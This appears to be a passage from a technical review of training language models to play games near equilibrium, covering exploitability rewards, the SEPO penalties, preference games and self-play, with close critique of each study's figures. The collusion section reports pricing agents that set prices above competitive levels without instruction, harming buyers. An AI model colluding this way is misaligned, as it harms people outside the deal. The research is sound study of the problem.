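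Gemp and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn the solver's policy. They recorded the policy at each decision point in 200 games and trained a small neural network to predict it from a numerical summary of the conversation. In new games, the network chose the instruction and the language model wrote the message. The researchers then considered a game in which two players each choose either this agent or the unguided model to play for them. At the approximate equilibrium, players chose the trained agent about 76 percent of the time in fruit trading but only 44 percent in scheduling.

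These figures show how often players sent the trained agent, not how often it won. Players would have sent it every time if it had been the better choice against both possible rivals. Gemp and colleagues suspect that the summaries captured a conversation's tone well but contained little about which day would suit. They also tested the network only on new games of the kind it had trained on, and they left training the language model itself to future work.

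Much of the later work also kept the language model's weights fixed. In Arnold's agent, which finished 55th of 198 teams, a solver picks the numbers and a language model writes the messages around them. One of its problems was that it used a formula for a game in which buyers judge each round afresh. Suppose half of all products are good, a good one is worth 100 to the buyer and a bad one 40, and the price is 80. The formula has the seller recommend every good product and half of the bad ones. Two-thirds of recommended products are then good, so a recommended product is worth 80 on average and the buyer has no reason to refuse. But some real buyers remembered earlier rounds, and after catching one bluff they bought much less for the rest of the game.

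Other researchers have used language models to help solve games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses them to write policies as program code, and *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to improve PSRO. Nie et al. and Arumugam et al. added an equilibrium signal to the language model's training, a step that Gemp et al. had left open.

### When the players are candidate answers

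Some methods for training models on human preferences also aim for a Nash equilibrium, but in a different game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes Nash learning from human feedback as a game between two policies that answer the same prompt. A preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other, and that probability is the payoff.

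Ordinary preference training gives each answer a score, but scores can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A, so no set of scores can match all three majorities. At equilibrium, the model gives each answer a third of the time, and no other policy's answers are preferred to the model's more than half the time.

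Standard algorithms for this game can circle the equilibrium, so only the average policy converges. Nash learning from human feedback prevents this by pulling the policy toward a fixed reference model, but this also shifts the equilibrium. Magnetic preference optimisation periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the final policy then converges to the original equilibrium, so a developer needs only one model. They illustrate the convergence problem in a small poker game, and their solution might also help train agents against opponents.

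The equilibrium does not protect the model against an opponent, because the person who writes the prompt is not a player. Prompts come from a fixed collection during training, and nobody searches for prompts that would lose the model's owner money. A counterparty could still learn which messages get the model to sell below cost, and people comparing replies might well prefer the polite one in which it agrees to the sale.

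## Exploitability as a training reward in matrix games

When a zero-sum game is small enough to write as a payoff table, a short program can compute a strategy's exploitability exactly. Some single row or column is always a best response to the strategy, so the program only has to try each one. Nie and colleagues used such tables to test whether a language model can learn to find equilibria when its only reward is low exploitability.

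The tables have no name or story. Each number is the amount that the row player receives and the column player pays. If p is the list of probabilities that the model writes for the row player and q its list for the column player, the NashConv of the pair, which Nie and colleagues call its exploitability, simplifies to

E(A, p, q) = [the best row's average payoff against q] − [the lowest average payoff that any column allows against p]

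where A is the table.

### Scoring one answer

Take this table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −2 | 1 |

Suppose the model answers that both players should choose each action with probability 1/2. Against this column strategy, the row player averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1 by playing top and (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5 by playing bottom. Against this row strategy, the column player loses an average of (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 by playing left and (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 by playing right. The exploitability is the row player's best average payoff minus the column player's smallest average loss, which is 1 − 0 = 1.

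Nie and colleagues divide this exploitability by twice the payoff range. The range here is 3 − (−2) = 5, so the result is 1/10 = 0.1 and the reward is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. They count an answer as a success only if its reward is above 0.9, so the even answer narrowly fails.

At equilibrium, the row player chooses top 3/7 of the time, the column player chooses left 2/7 of the time, and the row player earns an average of 1/7 per round. A column player who chooses left and right equally often can lose an average of 1 per round instead of 1/7, but that answer still comes very close to passing.

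The reward scale makes the threshold look stricter than it is. Exploitability cannot exceed the payoff range, so after the division it is at most 0.5, and even the worst valid answer gets a reward of 0.5. An answer can therefore pass with almost a fifth of the maximum exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, pairing the rock-heavy player with a uniform one gets a reward of about 0.94 and counts as solved.

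### Imitating a solver or learning from a score

Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B only on 2×2 and 3×3 tables of random whole numbers from −9 to 9. They compared SFT on a solver's answers with VERGE (Verifiable Equilibrium-Regret GRPO), their method that bases the reward on exploitability. In VERGE, the model wrote eight answers to each table.

The table gives success rates in percent. "Best of four" means the researchers sampled four answers and kept the least exploitable one. The figures for SFT and VERGE are averages over three training runs.

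| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, best of four | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Always choosing evenly | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximin rule | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| SFT, best of four | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| SFT, one answer | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
| VERGE, best of four | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |
| VERGE, one answer | 77 | 50 | 21 | 7 |

The original model solved every textbook game correctly when the prompt named the game, so its low scores here suggest that it had been recalling those answers. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut its success on 2×2 tables from 34 to 10 percent. The strict answer format may also have lowered scores. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, gave a valid answer only 8 percent of the time.

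Under the maximin rule, each player picks the single action whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule does well on small tables because optimal play on many of them requires no randomising. In a 2×2 table with four different payoffs, optimal play requires randomising only if the two largest payoffs lie on a diagonal, as 3 and 1 do in the example above. Two of the six possible pairs of cells are diagonals, so this happens in a third of random tables.

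The trained models look less impressive next to this rule. With one answer, SFT scores 33 percent on 5×5 tables, against 28 percent for maximin, but each evaluation used 50 tables, so the difference could be chance. VERGE scores lower than maximin, at 21 percent. Even on 3×3 tables, the size VERGE was trained on, its best of four did worse than maximin.

Keeping the best of four answers is fair when a program can score them, but a program with the payoff table could also solve the game directly.

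VERGE's results also varied a lot between runs, with its three runs reaching 58, 40 and 14 percent on 5×5 tables. When the researchers updated the model after very small batches, it collapsed within 500 steps. Much of SFT's lead probably comes from supplying a correct answer for every table, while VERGE can learn only from differences among the answers the model already produces.

### New payoffs and larger tables

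Nie and colleagues then drew the payoffs from a bell curve instead of choosing whole numbers with equal probability. Across three runs of each method on 100 tables, SFT solved an average of 49 percent of 8×8 tables and VERGE 36 percent, though VERGE's runs differed widely. An initial test had appeared to favor exploitability rewards, with VERGE solving 83 percent and SFT 50 percent, but it used only one run of each method on 30 tables.

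These tables of normally distributed payoffs are also a poor test at large sizes. Averaging over many columns brings the rows' payoffs close together, so choosing every option with equal probability leaves little to exploit. That strategy solved 47 percent of the 10×10 tables in the initial test, slightly more than SFT's later average of 44 percent, and all of the 20×20 tables.

On whole-number tables, where choosing evenly rarely works, both methods almost completely failed once the tables reached 12×12. In one test at that size, SFT solved 2 percent and VERGE 4 percent. Prompt length does not explain the failures, since success was still 83 percent on 3×3 problems padded with irrelevant text to the length of 12×12 ones.

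Another experiment enlarged 3×3 tables to 12×12 by adding bad options. Every new row paid the row player less than the original minimum, and every new column paid the row player more than the original maximum against the original rows. Neither player should use the new options, so the equilibrium does not change. SFT solved an average of 95 percent of these padded tables, and VERGE solved 90 percent in the one run tested. When random payoffs surrounded the same 3×3 block instead, success fell to 6 percent for SFT and 2 percent for VERGE.

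The trained models can therefore write a correct answer for a 12×12 table if only three rows and three columns matter. Nie and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the bad options. But if the original block is always in the top-left corner, a model could solve that corner and write zeros everywhere else. The results on random tables don't rule this out, because the same shortcut would fail on them too. Shuffling the rows and columns of the padded tables would distinguish the two explanations.

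Training on larger tables helped with calculation but hurt formatting. SFT on tables from 3×3 to 5×5 doubled success on 7×7 tables to 62 percent. But on 12×12 tables, the share of valid answers fell from 99 percent to zero because the model could no longer write a usable list of twelve probabilities. Training the model to write out its working brought the share of valid answers back to 93 percent, but only 4 percent succeeded, so forcing the output into the right format would not be enough.

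### What the stability theorem covers

Nie and colleagues prove that exploitability changes smoothly when payoffs change. If A and B are two tables of the same size and (p, q) is a fixed pair of strategies, then

|E(A, p, q) − E(B, p, q)| ≤ 2 × (the largest difference between matching entries of A and B)

To see why, suppose two payoff matrices differ by at most d in every entry. Each row's average against q then changes by at most d from one matrix to the other, so the highest row average does too. The same is true of the lowest column average against p. Exploitability is the highest row average minus the lowest column average, so it changes by at most 2d.

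A small change in a game's payoffs can completely change the solver's answer that SFT trains a model to imitate. Suppose the row player receives 1 for playing top against left and 4 for top against right, while bottom yields 1.01 and 4. The column player chooses left, so the row player should always choose bottom. If the 1.01 drops to 0.99, the row player should always choose top, but a model that still chose bottom would lose only 0.01.

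The theorem keeps the strategies fixed while the table changes, but a trained model writes new strategies for each table. The theorem does not limit how bad those can be, so it does not predict that a model trained on exploitability will cope better with unfamiliar payoffs. Nie and colleagues say that it does not guarantee anything about learned behaviour. It also can't connect a 3×3 table to a 5×5 one. The jumps in the solver's answers may do little harm anyway, since both answers are nearly equally good close to a jump.

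In *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee for unseen games. They measure a solver's answer by the largest regret of any player and show that this regret changes smoothly with the payoffs. With enough training games, a learned solver's average loss on new games is likely to be close to its loss on the training games. The new games must come from the same distribution and have the same number of actions, so the guarantee for a solver trained on 3×3 games could cover new 3×3 games, but not larger games or differently distributed payoffs.

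Duan and colleagues also trained small neural networks on five families of 300×300 games, such as price competition between two firms. On new games from the same family, their average loss was below 0.001, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for random strategies. These networks output probabilities directly, so training could adjust each one in the direction that lowered the loss, whereas VERGE gets only one score for each piece of text. The five families are also more regular than random tables, which probably made them easier to learn.

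### Why one answer cannot play both sides

An alternative to the exploitability score is self-play, with each answer scored once as the row player and once as the column player. Nie and colleagues prove that GRPO learns nothing from this if both scores go into the same group.

Suppose two answers earn 0.6 and 0.2 as the row player. As the column player, they earn −0.6 and −0.2. The average of the four rewards is 0, and their standard deviation is about 0.45. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the first answer an advantage of about 1.34 in one role and −1.34 in the other. Let g be the change in the weights that makes this answer more likely. Its total contribution to the update is

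1.34g − 1.34g = 0

The other answer's contributions cancel in the same way, in every batch and not just on average. Only the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model still affects training, and it contains no information about the game.

The problem arises because the same text receives both rewards. Self-RedTeam avoids it because its attacker and defender write different texts. Self-RedTeam also normalises rewards separately for each role, but that would not be enough on its own, since the two advantages would still be equal and opposite. VERGE avoids the problem by giving each pair of strategies a single reward.

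### Solving a game without playing it

In VERGE training, the model writes a probability for each move, and a program calculates how much an opponent could gain against a player who followed those probabilities. This makes the reward exact, but the model never plays against an opponent or chooses a move, and many models fail at choosing moves.

Foster's experiment shows how large that failure can be. In his version of matching pennies, raising one of the row player's prizes leaves that player's equilibrium mix at 50–50. But at the largest prize, all six models chose the better-paid move between 95 and 99.7 percent of the time when they reasoned without a random-number generator. Human subjects behaved similarly in an earlier experiment.

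The strongest current models find good moves in small games far more reliably than Nie and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model, but they also rarely randomise properly. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new two-player betting games, solved 27 of them, and tested ten models against the equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra's moves were almost always optimal against an equilibrium opponent.

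A model can break even against an equilibrium opponent and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore repeated the same prompt ten times at decisions where the equilibrium requires randomising. None of the models mixed its moves as the equilibrium does, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9 percent of these decisions.

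An opponent who knew a model's habits at these decisions could gain about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 against the weakest group. This assumes the model plays perfectly everywhere else, so the true exploitability could be higher. A strong model seems to lose little by being predictable in these games, whereas in matching pennies an opponent who can predict every move wins every round.

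### Fine-tuning toward a known equilibrium

Another approach adapts the preference game between two policies that answer the same prompt. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced a training method for that game, Nash-MD-PG. When the current model writes an answer y and its opponent writes y′, training changes the probability of y in proportion to

P(y is preferred to y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y) / μ(y))

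π is the current model's probability of an answer, μ is the starting model's, and τ sets how strongly training pulls the model back toward its start. If people would prefer y 70 percent of the time, the first two terms give a push of 0.2.

The opponent is a blend of the current model π and the starting model μ, with probabilities proportional to π(y′)^(1−β) · μ(y′)^β. Setting β to 0 gives self-play, and setting it to 1 makes the opponent the fixed starting model. In a summarisation task, a model trained with β = 0.125 was preferred 59 percent of the time over one trained by pure self-play, and 84 percent of the time over one trained only against the starting model. The advantage over self-play is modest, and Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately.

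Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, applied this method to the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and three other classic games. They preferred the answer whose joint play matched a chosen equilibrium. They also trained Gemma 3 12B with GRPO, rewarding it for naming the right action, answering questions about payoffs and following the format, and added ratings from language models. Much of this training requires the developer to know the equilibrium in advance, which VERGE does not.

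After training, the players reached the chosen equilibria much more often. In games with two equilibria, they usually settled on one, except in Chicken, where each player can swerve or stay and exactly one swerves at either equilibrium. Even after exchanging messages, the trained players often failed to agree on who would swerve. They agreed reliably only when Huh and Mohapatra trained another model to add instructions to the players' prompts. In the prisoner's dilemma, reaching the equilibrium meant that both players defected.

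In matching pennies, training both players led to mixed play with roughly equal payoffs. Huh and Mohapatra then trained only Player A against a frozen copy of the original model, partly to increase A's payoff. After two rounds of messages, Player A won significantly more than its opponent.

This result shows that the original model was exploitable, since an equilibrium player would have broken even whatever Player A did. It doesn't show that Player A became harder to exploit, and training against a fixed opponent can even make a player more predictable. The equal payoffs after training both players are not strong evidence of safety either, because Garcia Segura and colleagues' ordinary learners also broke even against each other but lost almost every round to a shaper. A better test would freeze each jointly trained player and train a new opponent to beat it.

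## Exploitability penalties in bargaining, auctions and poker

Nie and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly because each of their games fitted in a small table. Arumugam and colleagues wanted a similar training signal for games that last several rounds, so they estimated exploitability by having the model play a few fixed opponents. Their method, Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO), subtracts three penalties from the model's payoff:

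J = payoff − λ₁ × exploitability − λ₂ × collusion − λ₃ × harm to outsiders

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ differ between games. The model earns its payoff against a training pool of opponents. The exploitability term is the average amount by which opponents in a second pool, the exploit pool, earn more than the model. The collusion term comes from a third pool.

Arumugam and colleagues trained two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, on five games.

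| Game | Rules | Exploit pool |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Eight rounds | Two players, one of which always defects |
| Auction | Six rounds; an item is worth 2 or 4 to each bidder, bids are 1, 2 or 3, and the winner pays its bid | One player that always bids 3 |
| Single-issue negotiation | Four rounds; both players demand a share of 10 at the same time and get nothing if the demands exceed 10 | One player that demands 7 and one that demands 8 |
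| Multi-issue negotiation | Four rounds; both claim books, hats and balls, which they value differently, and get nothing if the claims exceed the supply | One player that claims everything and one that claims all of its two most valuable items |
| Kuhn poker | Six hands with a three-card deck | A near-equilibrium player and one that always bets |

In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and receives a jack, a queen or a king. Either player can bet one more chip, and the other must then match it or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The game is zero-sum, so Arumugam and colleagues set the weights for collusion and outside harm to zero.

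The models first learned to imitate rule-based players through SFT, then trained for up to 100 steps of GRPO with J as the reward.

### Scores before and after training

The table shows the exploit score at each stage, where lower is better. It leaves out Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma because the published figures for that case contradict each other.

| Game | Model | Original | After SFT | After SEPO |
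|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Single-issue negotiation | Gemma | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Single-issue negotiation | Qwen | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Multi-issue negotiation | Gemma | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| Multi-issue negotiation | Qwen | 0.78 | 1.72 | 2.03 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
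| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0 |

The most striking row is Gemma's in multi-issue negotiation. SFT made the model far easier to exploit, and SEPO reversed nearly all of that increase but left the model no less exploitable than the original. Its average payoff did rise by 81 percent, from 6.04 to 10.93. Across the table, SEPO left the exploit score lower than the original model's in five rows and higher in four.

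Qwen's score of zero in Kuhn poker comes from step 75 of training. By the final step, the score had risen to 0.847, worse than before training. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the rise to drift away from the starting model and advise developers to watch the score throughout training. That is sensible, but a developer who picks the checkpoint that does best against two particular opponents will tend to overestimate how well it does against others.

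### What a score of zero means

Qwen was not playing an equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker at step 75, although Arumugam and colleagues treat an exploit score of zero as a sign of equilibrium. By their own figures, Qwen lost an average of 0.267 chips per hand to the training pool. An equilibrium strategy loses at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per hand on average, even if it always acts first, which is the worse position. The exploit score did not include Qwen's losses to players in the training pool because it counted only the two players in the exploit pool.

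Gemma could also be exploitable despite its exploit score of zero. *Skill Issue* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 E4B, without this training, almost never bluffs in Kuhn poker by betting with a jack. Suppose a player follows an equilibrium strategy except that it never bluffs when acting second. If it bets after a check, it must have the king, so an opponent with the queen can safely fold. An opponent who knows this wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18, which makes the player exploitable by 1/9 in that position. Over both positions, however, the player breaks even against an equilibrium opponent and wins 1/9 per hand from one that always bets, so its exploit score would be zero.

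The tests also used only 120 hands against each opponent. Over that many hands, luck typically moves the average by about a tenth of a chip, so a loss of this size would be hard to detect even if the pool included the right opponent.

In negotiation, the score can reward bad play. Against an opponent who always demands 7 out of 10, the most a model can earn is 3, by asking for 3, but the opponent then earns 4 more than the model. If the model asks for 5, neither gets anything and the difference is 0. With a penalty weight of 1, the first choice gives J = 3 − 4 = −1 and the second gives 0, so training would favour the failed deal. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that the original Gemma scored zero in this game because it asks for whatever the opponent leaves. But that policy would give the two players in the exploit pool 7 and 8 against Gemma's 3 and 2, for a score of 5. The score of zero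 suggests that Gemma was not making those deals.

Poker programs are a much larger example of how little results against a pool of opponents can reveal about exploitability. The best three programs in a 2016 competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another (the big blind is the larger forced bet). Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an attacker that knows a program's strategy, infers its likely cards from its bets, and looks one move ahead. Every competition program they tested lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand to this attacker, whereas folding every hand would have lost 0.75. The ranking also did not identify the least exploitable program, which had lost to one of the others in the competition. *DeepStack* (2017) notes the same lack of connection between match results and exploitability in limit poker.

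Kuhn poker has only 12 decision points, few enough to calculate exploitability exactly. *StratFormer* (2026) computes exact best responses in Leduc poker, which has 936 decision points. Arumugam and colleagues could have estimated how often each model bets, calls or folds at each of the 12 points in Kuhn poker, then computed its true exploitability with a short program.

### What the demonstrations taught

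Arumugam and colleagues conclude that SFT consistently weakens a model's resistance to exploitation because imitating cooperative players makes it too accommodating. Their main results don't show a consistent effect. The exploit score rose after SFT in four of the eight model-game pairs and fell in the other four, and one of the rises is the unreliable figure for Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma.

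The explanation does fit negotiation, where the score rose in every case, including two that appear only in the appendix. Half of the single-issue demonstrations came from players that demand an even split or gradually concede. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, about half came from players that always defect or that never cooperate again after being betrayed, and SFT made Qwen less exploitable. In Kuhn poker, 45 percent came from a near-equilibrium player, and both models' scores fell. What the demonstrations contain therefore seems to matter more than the use of SFT itself. (Even in Kuhn poker, a model that copied all the demonstrations faithfully would learn a blend of several strategies, not an equilibrium.)

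Stronger evidence for this comes from an experiment that varied the demonstrations. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one agent has $100 and instructions to keep as much of it as possible, while another asks for money for a good cause. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant was always the persuader, so the model rarely saw a request refused. When the trained model held the money, it gave away 84 percent, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning. The change appeared from the first turn, when the average gift rose from about $5 to $30.

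The opposite training also worked. When Sadab and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate two agents that had never lost, the share it gave away fell from 95 percent to 1 percent.

This matters to companies that fine-tune models for sales or fundraising, because the persuasion data contained nothing adversarial. The requests in the game were also legitimate, so a standard test for compliance with harmful requests would not have detected the problem. In a tournament of 1,049 games among 15 agents, which agent held the money explained 47 percent of the variation in the amount transferred, while which agent asked for it explained 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent. But an agent loses nothing by refusing in this game, whereas a negotiator that learned only to refuse would lose profitable deals.

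Imitation can also be safer than reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), imitation made models selective about which deals they accepted, and reinforcement learning then made them close deals too readily.

### A penalty that cancels

GRPO learns by comparing several rollouts, which here are games that the model plays from the same starting point. In the algorithm as Arumugam and colleagues print it, every rollout in a group receives the same penalty P. If uᵢ is the payoff of rollout i and ū is the group's average payoff, the comparison becomes

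(uᵢ − P) − (ū − P) = uᵢ − ū

so the penalty disappears. For example, suppose two rollouts earn 3 and 1. Their average is 2, so the first is 1 above average and the second 1 below. A shared penalty of 2 turns the rewards into 1 and −1, which average 0, and the first is again 1 above and the second 1 below. GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards, but subtracting a constant does not change the spread. Arumugam and colleagues make the comparison separately for each round of the game, and the penalty cancels there in the same way.

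A shared penalty cancels, so the paper's text also describes a version in which each rollout gets its own opponent from the exploit pool and its own penalty. If one rollout earns 3 and has a penalty of 3, while another earns 1 and has no penalty, their rewards are 0 and 1, and training favours the second rollout instead of the first.

Besides varying between rollouts, the penalty has to depend on the moves in the rollout it is attached to. A penalty taken from separate games would favour some rollouts over others at random. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimisation, proves that a reward term that doesn't depend on the chosen action has no effect on the update on average and only adds noise. Drawing different opponents for different rollouts also adds noise, since a rollout can look bad just because its opponent was tougher.

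Adding the penalty to the payoff before the comparison loses more information. *GDPO* (2026) considers two rollouts, each with two rewards that can be 0 or 1. The pair of totals can take six forms, but GRPO reduces them to two, where either the rollouts are equal or one is better by a standard amount. A rollout that does better on one reward therefore gets the same credit as one that does better on both. *GDPO* instead normalises each reward separately before combining them. Larger groups preserve more differences, though SEPO's settings list only four rollouts per opponent.

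The experiment in SEPO's appendix compares normalising over whole games with normalising round by round in the prisoner's dilemma. The original model's exploit score was 0.33. It stayed at 0.33 ± 0.02 with whole-game normalisation and fell to 0.312 ± 0.011 with round-by-round normalisation. The difference of 0.018 is within the stated uncertainty, so the experiment does not show that the penalty works. The original model's score here also matches neither model's score in the main results.

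Measuring the penalty's contribution would require training the same models on payoff alone. Arumugam and colleagues did not do this, although they conclude that SEPO reached equilibria that reward-only training cannot reach. Their code would show which version of the penalty they ran, but not how the models would have performed without it.

Training on payoff alone could plausibly explain much of the rise in Gemma's earnings and the drop in its exploit score. The training pool for multi-issue negotiation contains a fair player, a tit-for-tat player and one that concedes. A model that learns to claim more would earn more from the conceding player. Claiming more would also make more deals fail against the greedy players in the exploit pool, and failed deals are scored as perfectly safe.

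Other experiments show that reward alone can make a model a tougher bargainer. When Hua and colleagues rewarded a buyer only for its final outcome, the share of its opening offers below its target price rose from 3 to 78 percent. The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also learned from economic reward, and it remained effective against stronger sellers that were not used in training. SEPO's results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can reverse the harm done by training on accommodating demonstrations, but they do not show that the exploitability penalty is responsible.

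### Why collusion needs its own penalty

Arumugam and colleagues worry that agents will coordinate on an equilibrium that harms other people. An exploitability penalty can't prevent this, because neither colluding agent exploits the other.

For example, suppose each bidder in their auction is equally likely to value the item at 2 or 4. In a single round, it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their value, which is 1 or 2. If both always bid 1 instead, they each gain at the seller's expense.

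| | Each bidder's average profit | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium bids | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Both always bid 1 | 1 | 1 |

The colluding bidders earn equal amounts, so the exploit score is zero. In a single round, a bidder with a value of 4 would do better to bid 2 and win outright. But if the same bidders keep meeting, each can punish a higher bid by bidding more in later rounds, and this threat can make collusion an equilibrium too.

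Language models sometimes price above the competitive level without instructions to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which pricing agents did this, and in which small changes to the prompt greatly changed how far prices rose above that level. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the Nash equilibrium in at least about 99 percent of rounds when two sellers competed. Under one prompt, Llama-3.1 8B instead sold below cost for most of the experiment.

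SEPO's results include no separate collusion score, so they do not show whether its collusion penalty helps. The score for outside harm fell in the auction, from 0.490 to 0.255 for Qwen and from 0.380 to 0.208 for Gemma, but all of Gemma's improvement came from SFT.

The choice of collusive opponents is also questionable. In single-issue negotiation, the collusive pool consists of a player that demands half, and no outsider loses when two players split 10 evenly. In the prisoner's dilemma, it consists of a player that always cooperates, although mutual cooperation is what Advantage Alignment was designed to reach. Collusion is a problem when it harms someone outside the deal, so the penalty makes more sense in the auction.

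Arumugam and colleagues attribute the poor auction results to the lack of a Nash equilibrium against the player that always bids 3. But the game has an equilibrium, as the example shows, and a best response to that player is to bid 3 when the item is worth 4 and less than 3 when it is worth 2. This earns an average of 0.25 per round, while the player that always bids 3 averages 0. A model could therefore earn a profit and an exploit score of zero against this opponent.

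### Opponents outside the pools

SEPO's exploit score uses the same opponents in training and testing. The three pools also overlap, although Arumugam and colleagues describe them as disjoint. The player that demands 8 is in both the training and exploit pools for single-issue negotiation, and the near-equilibrium poker player is in both pools for Kuhn poker. The researchers define another measure, the model's payoff against unfamiliar opponents, but leave it out of their results tables. They also report no test on a game absent from training.

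*AlphaExploitem* (2026) does include such tests, but for poker agents that are not language models. It measures their winnings in Kuhn and Leduc poker against opponent types held out of training, and separately against a computed equilibrium. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that their pools may not represent the people an agent would meet, and recommend tests with human players before anyone uses SEPO in a real market. PSRO could enlarge the exploit pool by training a new attacker whenever the model learns to resist the existing ones.

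## Whether skill learned in self-play carries over to new games and opponents

Arumugam and colleagues tested each model on the game it had trained on, against largely the same opponents. Other researchers have asked whether a model that learns by playing itself also gets better at other things. There are four kinds of transfer to look for:

- to new instances of the same game, such as a secret word that never came up in training
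- to new opponents in the same game
- to new games
- to tasks that are not games, such as mathematics problems

A model can succeed at one kind of transfer and fail at the others. New instances of the same game are the easiest, and the smallest games have hardly any. Kuhn poker has only six possible deals, so a model soon sees them all. Only tests against new opponents give direct evidence about exploitability, and even those can mislead.

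### Beating GPT-4 and losing to tree search

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, trained Qwen2-7B on tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough (a simplified relative of chess), Nim, Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. In their method, SCO-PAL, the model first plays 1,000 games of each. A program then calculates how often each move in each position was followed by a win. The model learns to imitate the moves that won more than half the time, and a further round of training makes it more likely to choose good moves and less likely to choose bad ones.

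The researchers compared several training opponents: a player that moves at random, a tree-search program set to six different strengths, and a copy of the model. The copy worked best. When one side is much stronger, it keeps winning in the same few ways, so the games contain less variety and a lopsided mix of good and bad moves. The quantity of data doesn't explain the advantage, because the trained model got worse when the researchers duplicated moves from games against the weakest search program to match the number from self-play.

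The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over the six games, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Opponent | Original model | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.4 | 54.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1 | 64.8 |
| Random moves | 52.4 | 70.2 |
| Tree search, 1,000 simulations | 5.8 | 10.6 |

The players took turns to go first, so optimal play guarantees an average of at least 50 percent in each of these games. A best-responding opponent does at least as well against the model as any other opponent does. Measured in percentage points, therefore,

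exploitability ≥ 50 − (win rate against any one opponent)

A model's win rate against one opponent gives only a lower bound on its exploitability, so a high win rate cannot prove that the model is unexploitable. The result against GPT-4 gives a bound of −4.8, which is uninformative because exploitability can't be negative. The low win rate against tree search does prove that the model is exploitable, with a bound of 39.4 on a scale that stops at 50. The same calculation gives 44.2 before training.

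The trained model lost all 100 of its games of Nim against the search program. The games started with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 matches, a position from which a perfect player who moves second always wins. The model moved second in half the games, so it lost those 50 games from a winning position. The search program had no information about the model's habits, which an opponent trained against the model could also have exploited.

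Zhang, Rong and colleagues also report that the model's regret fell by about 30 percent in Nim and tic-tac-toe, which they take as progress toward equilibrium. But low regret doesn't guarantee low exploitability, as the rock-heavy player showed.

### One model, 98.6 percent and 1.1 percent

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation. One model plays both sides, and reinforcement learning compares each result with the average for that game and role, much as Self-RedTeam does. They trained one model on all three games and a separate specialist on each, then had the specialists play one another. This cross-play tests a model against opponents that learned separately.

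None of the specialists had practised Pig, a dice game in which a player rolls as often as it likes and adds up the points, but loses the turn's points on rolling a 1. The negotiation specialist won 98.6 percent of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 1.1 percent against the other two specialists. Its high win rate against Gemini therefore did not show that it had mastered the game.

Win rates within self-play are no more informative. At three points in training, the SPIRAL model won between 50.9 and 52.3 percent of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret these near-even results as a sign that the opponent kept getting harder to beat. That may be right, but a player that cycles from rock to paper to scissors also beats its latest predecessor every time, without getting better overall.

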